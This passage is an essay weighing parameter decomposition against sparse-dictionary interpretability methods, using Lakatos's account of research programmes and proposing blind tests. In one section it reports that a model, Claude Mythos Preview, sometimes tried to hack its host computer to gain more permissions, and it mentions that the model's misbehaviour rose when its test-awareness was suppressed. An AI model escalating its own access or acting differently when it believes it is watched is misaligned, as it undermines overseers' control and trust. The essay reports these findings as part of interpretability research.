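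The "iy" neuron shows why the definition matters. "iy" and "do it yourself" share no property but are linked by a chain of associations, and a long enough chain can link almost any two concepts. Whether such a neuron has one function with an offshoot or two functions is partly a matter of labelling. With a sample of 500, the sampling error on the 70% figure is about four percentage points, so the uncertainty is mostly about the definition. The 2023 project also used weaker tools and a different standard, and thezvi points out that interpretability did not jump from 1.7% to 90% on any like-for-like measure.

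People who look for something in common among a neuron's strongest inputs will usually find it, so a description is convincing only if it also predicts the neuron's response to new inputs. Hindustan Times reports that the V-shape neuron doesn't respond to the face of a dobermann or to a snail's shell. These cases are good evidence for the V-shape description if Cammarata predicted them, but much weaker evidence if he used them to arrive at it.

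Nanda also worries that even if researchers understand part of what a neuron does, it will be hard to guarantee that they understand all of it, and that a harmless-looking neuron could do something dangerous in combination with another. This applies to any list of parts. Learning that a neuron detects pointed shapes doesn't explain how the next layer uses that information, which was also the complaint about sparse autoencoders.

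### The premise at risk

Both programmes began from the observation that single neurons don't work as units of study. If 90% of them do work, the best-known reason for training a sparse dictionary on a layer's neurons no longer applies. A dictionary with many more entries than the layer has neurons would then mostly split neurons that were already understandable.

Parameter decomposition is vulnerable in a different way, because a list of neurons is already a decomposition of the MLP layers and requires no training. Each neuron has its own row in the matrix that feeds it and its own column in the matrix that carries its output away. These rows and columns are rank-one pieces that add up exactly to the weights. Braun and colleagues ruled out this decomposition because they expected a network to need many neurons but few mechanisms on each input. Arora and colleagues' result is therefore a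 greater threat to parameter decomposition than Cammarata's audit, which is about what neurons mean rather than how many the model needs at once. However, VPD's standard is stricter than a count of active neurons, because every combination of the unneeded parts has to be removable.

In Lakatos's terms, Cammarata is reviving the programme that both rival programmes replaced. He keeps its core claim, that neurons are a network's natural parts, and blames the anomalies on poor tools and descriptions, much as Prout's supporters blamed impure samples. They turned out to be right about the atoms, but impurities did not explain the anomalies. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, similarly says in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* that Cammarata may be right about his finding but wrong about what it means.

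Even if the claim is correct, researchers in the other two programmes would also still have much to do. Attention layers have no neurons of this kind, and VPD's most distinctive results concern attention computations that span several heads. Superposition would also remain in the stream of activations that connects the layers. The four-layer model that VPD decomposed has 12,288 MLP neurons, all writing into a stream of 768 dimensions. If most of those neurons do separate jobs, their output directions can't all be at right angles, so later layers still have to read overlapping signals.

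## Tests that would decide between the two programmes

On Lakatos's account, the better programme is the one that has predicted more new facts. This standard is awkward to apply to decomposition methods because they are trained, and a good result may only mean that researchers designed the loss function to produce it.

### Facts nobody knew and facts nobody used

Under Lakatos's original definition of a novel fact, the value of evidence depends on when somebody happened to collect it. The drift in Mercury's orbit would not count as novel, because astronomers knew of it long before Einstein explained it.

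In 1973 the philosopher Elie Zahar proposed that a fact is novel if it wasn't part of the problem that led to the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) notes that his example, Mercury, illustrates a different rule: a fact is novel if the theorist didn't use it to build the theory. John Worrall developed this second rule, which philosophers call use-novelty. *State of the field* reports that it replaced the older definition based on time. For example, suppose a physicist uses Monday's measurement to set a theory's one adjustable constant. If the theory then gives the right value for a ten-year-old measurement that she never consulted, the old measurement is use-novel even though it was already known.

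Critics object that use-novelty makes the strength of evidence depend on what the theorist knew and intended. This is less of a problem in machine learning, where the loss function and training data record much, but not all, of what went into a result. In attribution-based parameter decomposition, settings were chosen by searching for ones that reproduced the known mechanisms, so those mechanisms were used even though they don't appear in the loss.

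A result can be evidence even if a method was trained to produce it. In Colin Howson's example, someone draws many tickets from an urn and uses them to estimate the share that are black. The estimate is built to fit the draws, but the draws still support it well because everybody already accepts how drawing from an urn works. Similarly, a low reconstruction loss can support one decomposition over another for someone who already accepts that networks divide into such parts, but it gives much less reason to accept that they do.

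A fact can also be novel because no available hypothesis had already predicted it. The philosopher Deborah Mayo's blog, Error Statistics, lists this kind of novelty alongside the other two, and it matters most when comparing rivals. Toy networks whose mechanisms match their input features one to one can't favour either programme in this sense, because both methods should succeed on them.

Zahar also distinguished three ways a repair to a theory can be ad hoc. It may make no new predictions, it may make new predictions but none that have been confirmed, or it may go against the spirit of the programme. Blaming bad settings for a failed decomposition is ad hoc in the first way unless somebody says which settings would have worked. If somebody does, it is still ad hoc in the second way until a decomposition with those settings succeeds.

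### What activation-based methods have found in large models

Activation-based methods have a much longer record on large models. *J-Space* (2026) recounts that Anthropic's 2025 attribution graphs traced hidden multi-step reasoning, planning in poetry and multilingual circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The graphs came from cross-layer transcoders, whose training didn't reward finding a plan for a poem, so the findings are use-novel. But researchers discovered them with the programme's tools rather than deriving them from its hard core, the assumption that networks represent features as sparsely active directions. The findings therefore support that assumption less than a confirmed prediction would.

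Anthropic's main result of 2026 involves no trained dictionary. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for directions in a model's activations that make it more likely to say a given word, now or later. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the activations h changes the final layer's activations at that position and later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

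```
J        =  average of  ∂h_final / ∂h
scores   =  softmax( W_U × norm( J h ) )
```

W_U is the matrix that turns the model's final activations into a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens form a short list of words that the activations make the model more likely to say. The averaging removes connections that exist in only one context. For instance, the idea of an enemy might make "France" more likely in a British text about the Napoleonic Wars, but the two have no general connection.

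The listed words often name intermediate steps. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes an example in which a model was asked for the currency of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower. "France" appeared in the list, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with "China", the model answered with the yuan.

Gurnee and colleagues also derived a "strong prediction" from their account. If a model's silent reasoning uses representations of things it might say, then changing what it would say if interrupted should also change what it does when it is not interrupted. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved in the uninterrupted contexts, which they had not trained directly, and ablating the new representations largely reversed the improvement.

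This is a good novel prediction, but it is unclear which assumptions it supports. It is evidence that models reason with sparsely active directions, but not evidence for learned dictionaries, because these directions come from the model's derivatives and vocabulary. The method also uses information about later computation, as Chughtai and Bushnaq had recommended. The method covers only part of what a model represents. It misses many concepts that take more than one token, and Astral Codex Ten quotes Anthropic's finding that the directions account for a median of only 6 to 7% of the variance in a concept's vector.

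Anthropic also still uses sparse autoencoders. Astral Codex Ten describes an investigation of Claude Mythos Preview, which had sometimes tried to hack the computer it was running on to gain more permissions. Dictionary entries for security risks and unsafe code were active at those moments. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed these entries, the model became more aggressive, apparently because the entries had been restraining it. Someone who knew only what the entries represented might well have expected the model to become less aggressive.

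### Which successes were predictions

| Result | Predicted in advance? | Trained or tuned for? | Reproduced by others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number of subcomponents stays flat as capacity grows | Yes, in 2025 | Not directly | No |
| Parameter decomposition recovers mechanisms in toy networks | The answers were known | Partly, through the choice of settings | Partly |
| Swapping two subcomponents swaps "np" and "pd" | Not as a published prediction | No | No |
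| Dictionary entries are readable | Hoped for | Sparsity was, readability wasn't | Yes, but also on random networks |
| Attribution graphs reveal planning and hidden steps | No | No | The method on a smaller model, with mixed results |
| Training a model's reflections changes its other behaviour | Yes | Not in the contexts tested | Not yet |

The flat count is the table's best entry for parameter decomposition, because sparse dictionaries gave no reason to expect it. But it is weakened by the fact that the same group made the prediction and ran the test. Toy-model recoveries have more outside support. Christensen and Smith recovered an induction head, and Mayner used the released training recipes to recover published mechanisms. Mayner also preregistered a prediction about how best to group subcomponents and reported that it failed. More experiments of this kind would make the table much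 easier to fill in.

Anthropic's work on verbalizable representations received unusual scrutiny before publication. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic, says that the company invited comments from Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory behind the work. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe several rounds of discussion during which Anthropic changed its report, partly in response to their queries. Such critical reading can improve an experiment but does not replicate it.

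### Why equal sparsity is not enough

Testing which method reproduces the model better with the same number of active parts should not decide between the programmes. Both methods are trained for a version of this score, so a win is weak evidence about how networks work. Bushnaq and colleagues themselves call good reconstruction "necessary (though not sufficient)" for a decomposition that matches the model's mechanisms.

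The lookup table of training inputs would score highest. A test on new text would rule out the lookup table, but not the composed dictionary for coloured shapes, which describes new red squares as exactly as those in the training data.

Counting parts also assumes that parts are comparable. Bushnaq and colleagues use Occam's razor to favour fewer parts, "assuming the objects use a similar amount of computational machinery". Part of the dispute is whether a transcoder entry, which has its own nonlinear function, uses about as much machinery as a piece of one matrix.

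A better test must also assess separately whether the parts are the network's own mechanisms and whether they help people monitor or change the network. The directions that Gurnee and colleagues found help detect when a model represents its situation as a test, though nobody claims that they divide the model into mechanisms. A parameter decomposition could identify every mechanism correctly and still be impractical to use. Each programme could therefore do better on a different question, and averaging the two scores would not settle the disagreement.

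### Mechanisms that somebody has planted

The most direct way to test whether either method finds a network's true mechanisms is to use networks whose mechanisms are already known. A third party could compile a short program into a transformer's weights, or plant a mechanism in a network and then continue training it, and keep the mechanism secret. A team from each programme would choose its settings on practice networks, and both teams would have the same computing budget, including the compute used to choose settings. The third party would then compare the parts each team found with the known mechanisms.

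Some of the networks should do the same thing in different ways. For example:

```
first network:     y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)
second network:    y = 2 ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 10) + 10
```

Both networks output the absolute value of x for any x from −10 to 10. A transcoder trained on that range gets identical inputs and outputs from both, so it can't distinguish them. But their weights differ. The first network needs one neuron for positive inputs and the other for negative inputs. The second needs its second neuron for every input, and its first neuron as well for positive inputs.

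Supporters of parameter decomposition should expect their method to find this difference. A transcoder should, according to its supporters, describe what each layer computes, and they could reply that the rest is an implementation detail. An autoencoder trained on the hidden neurons would at least receive different activations from the two networks, so the test is harder for transcoders than for activation-based methods in general.

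The nearest existing results are toy experiments in which Bushnaq and colleagues showed that stochastic parameter decomposition identified known mechanisms better than its predecessor did. However, they knew the answers in advance and did not run a rival method. Supporters of parameter decomposition could blame a loss in a blind test on the settings, while supporters of transcoders could blame one on the differences between compiled and trained networks. The second excuse has some merit, and the developers of parameter decomposition acknowledge in a footnote that one would first have to accept that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks. Training the network further after planting the mechanism would weaken this excuse, but it might also change the mechanism.

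### The greater-than circuit in GPT-2 Small

A more realistic version of the test uses a trained language model with a circuit that researchers already understand. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports such a test with cross-layer transcoders. GPT-2 Small has to complete the second year in "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found in 2023 that some of the model's MLP neurons suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones.

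Goodfire's researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 entries on 100 million tokens. They drew an attribution graph for the 1711 prompt and took the 16 entries with the most influence on each of the ten most likely completions. Then they varied the starting year across about 100 prompts and measured how strongly each entry promoted each possible answer.

The method found relevant entries without the laborious experiments behind the original account. But few of them behaved like the known neurons:

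- The strongest entry for the answer "18" promoted large numbers, especially those above 60, almost regardless of the starting year. It could promote 62 after 90.
- One entry affected the answer only for starting years from 6 to 14, and another only for 11.
- An entry that ranked 14th of 137 did the reverse of the task and promoted small numbers.
- Another promoted even numbers after odd ones, and was also active between contrasting words, as in "pros and cons".

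The narrow entries look like a lookup table for particular years, as critics of sparse dictionaries would expect. However, choosing entries from a prompt about 1711 will inevitably pick up any that respond only to 11. Goodfire's researchers suggest that combining many prompts might reveal a cleaner circuit. They also warn that their measure of influence was designed for neurons, each of which writes to the model's main stream once, while a cross-layer entry writes to it at several layers. Both points are reasonable, and a follow-up could test them.

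Goodfire also employs the main developers of parameter decomposition, so it has an interest in the rival method. None of them co-wrote this study, which was fairly favourable to transcoders and called its results a validation of their ability to find interesting structure. The larger problem is that the study set no criterion for success and tested no competing method. A decisive version would also run parameter decomposition on the same prompts and fix the scoring beforehand. Supporters of parameter decomposition should predict parts that work across many starting years, because a part meant only for 1711 would cause errors when random masks switched it on for 1750.

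Even then, the "known" answer consists of neurons, so a method could fail to match that answer because it divides the same computation differently. The tester should therefore also score how well each team predicts the effect of removing the parts it found.

### Networks with random weights

Heap and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders got similar readability scores on trained and random networks. Nobody seems to have published the same control for parameter decomposition. Its supporters should expect a trained network to need far fewer parts per input than a random one.

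This prediction may be wrong, because parameter decomposition might find sparse, readable parts in a random network for the same reason that autoencoders do, which is that text inputs have sparse structure. Suppose a layer has any 2 × 2 matrix and its inputs are always multiples of (1, 0) or (0, 1). The matrix's two columns give rank-one parts that add up to the weights, and each input needs only one of them. This is true whether the weights are trained or random.

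A second problem with the experiment is that a random language model's predictions may barely depend on its input. Removing most of its weights would then hardly change those predictions, so nearly every part would look unimportant. A fair comparison should measure the damage from removing a part relative to the damage from removing everything, or randomise one layer of a trained model and check that layer's own output.

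If random networks needed as few parts as trained ones, sparsity would be a poor argument for the hard core of parameter decomposition. Its supporters could blame sparse inputs, and could check this by giving both networks inputs that aren't sparse. Supporters of dictionaries have already blamed the scoring procedure for a similar result, and Heap and colleagues gave them some support by showing that dictionaries have more abstract entries in the later layers of trained networks. This excuse would become a confirmed prediction if a new measure separated trained from random networks on models nobody had used to design it.

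### Predictions about unfamiliar text

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that dictionaries make it hard to predict how a network will behave on a different kind of data, because a dictionary's functions have a different form from the network's own. This argument commits them to showing that parameter decomposition predicts such behaviour better. To test this, both teams could train on English prose, freeze their parts, and then move to computer code. Before running the model on code, each team would write down how removing particular parts should change the model's output. A tester would then remove those parts from the original model and score the forecasts.

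The parameter decomposition team must make its forecasts using only the subcomponents it selects as important. All the subcomponents together add up to the model's weights, so running them all would reproduce the model's behaviour on any text, even if the decomposition were bad.

At x = −20, for example, the first of the two networks for absolute value outputs 20 and the second outputs 10. A decomposition that has learned to select the second neuron for negative inputs gets both right. A transcoder trained between −10 and 10 cannot distinguish the networks, so it must be wrong about at least one. But a language model may use the same features for prose and code, in which case supporters of dictionaries should expect the entries to carry over well from one to the other.

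The existing evidence is indirect. Bushnaq and colleagues found that transcoders trained on the final output did much worse when the activations they received were changed, but the kind of text stayed the same. Vigouroux and Sharkey found that their numpy and pandas swap worked inside realistic code, but they had chosen parts specifically for those phrases. The Mythos result shows that a sensible prediction about a dictionary entry can have the wrong sign.

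A losing team could blame the component that selects the active parts, which may not have learned to handle code. This component is the causal importance function in parameter decomposition and the encoder in transcoders. The tester can check by retraining only that component on code, keeping the rank-one parts or the decoder directions frozen. If the forecasts improve greatly, the selecting component was at fault.

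### Edits with equal side effects

A different test would compare the methods' usefulness. A third party would choose, say, 50 behaviours to change, so that no team could pick easy cases. Each team would adjust the strength of its edit until the side effects on ordinary text reached a fixed limit, and the method that changed the target behaviours most would win. The test should include a weight edit from parameter decomposition, ordinary fine-tuning, and steering vectors.

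The side effects must be held constant because a strong enough intervention can change almost anything. In one Mythos experiment, researchers suppressed the model's awareness that it might be in a test, and some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly. Astral Codex Ten notes that Anthropic did not report whether the suppression also made the model less capable.

If subcomponents are real mechanisms, editing one should need few examples and work in contexts the editor never tried. Fine-tuning should do better when examples are plentiful. The emoticon edit roughly fitted this pattern, since it beat fine-tuning only on general text and only when fine-tuning had ten examples. Supporters of activation-based methods should expect steering to be as precise as a weight edit while using fewer resources.

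Cao and colleagues made the closest comparison on a large model, Qwen3 8B. They removed parts from one matrix and divided the change in the target features by the change in all the others. They also compared this concentration with the result of removing the same number of random parts from the same decomposition:

| Method | Concentration, one target | Relative to random parts | Concentration, several targets | Relative to random parts |
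|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD, the hybrid method | 0.053 | 6.7 | 0.044 | 11.1 |
| Transcoder for a single matrix | 0.050 | 2.5 | 0.039 | 2.0 |
| Adversarial parameter decomposition | 0.020 | 0.9 | 0.017 | 0.8 |

The hybrid's edits and the transcoder's were about equally concentrated. The hybrid looks much better in the comparison with random parts because its random parts were less precise, which gave it a lower baseline. Someone who wants to edit a model should care about the absolute figures. Adversarial parameter decomposition does badly on both measures, though its supporters could object that a sparse autoencoder defined the targets.

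Bushnaq and colleagues suggest combining parameter decomposition with fine-tuning by training a low-rank update that can only use the input or output directions of chosen subcomponents. If this worked better than ordinary fine-tuning when side effects were equal, that would be good evidence that the directions are useful. The tester would also have to try directions from a transcoder before crediting the improvement to parameter decomposition.

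### A model with billions of parameters

Adversarial parameter decomposition has been used on 28 million weights, and its developers say it is more or less ready for models people care about. Cao and colleagues' hybrid covered all 72 matrices of GPT-2 Small (about 85 million weights), but its pieces don't have to add up to those weights. The test is to decompose every attention and MLP matrix of an openly available model with several billion weights, and to publish the total computation, including failed runs. The team should state in advance how many active parts it will allow per token and how much damage it will accept from specified ablations.

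The amount of computation required could decide which programme is more practical. In the four-layer model, the importance function had about 19 times as many weights as it helped to decompose. At the same ratio, a model with 8 billion weights would need an importance function with about 150 billion. Training that function on the same amount of text would take nearly 300 times as much computation as it did for the four-layer model, and a larger model might well need more text. Bushnaq and colleagues hope for better importance functions and adversaries, but nobody has shown how much computation these would save.

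For models with billions of weights, the closest result comes from Cao and colleagues, who compared methods on only one matrix in each model. On Gemma 2 2B, the subcomponents scored at chance on readability, and the sets of tokens on which they were active overlapped by 44% on average, compared with 3% for the hybrid. This overlap suggests that training had failed to separate them at all. Adding a loss on the matrix's output reduced the overlap to 14% but raised the readability score only from 0.20 to 0.25.

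Supporters of parameter decomposition can attribute the failure to shorter training (2 billion tokens instead of about 13 billion) and a smaller importance function (five transformer blocks instead of eight). Both explanations are easy to test on the same matrix. If longer training and a larger importance function produced distinct, readable parts, the original settings would have caused the failure. If they didn't, the developers would have to change the method again or explain why small models divide into parts and larger ones don't.

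Activation-based methods have already met the size requirement, but they have not passed the whole test. Their supporters should expect them to produce a sparse description of a large model with less compute, and could blame a poor result on too small a dictionary or on the difficulty of replacing attention layers. They would have to report the unexplained error as carefully as the compute used, since a dictionary that takes little compute but leaves most of the model's behaviour in the error term has not decomposed the model either.
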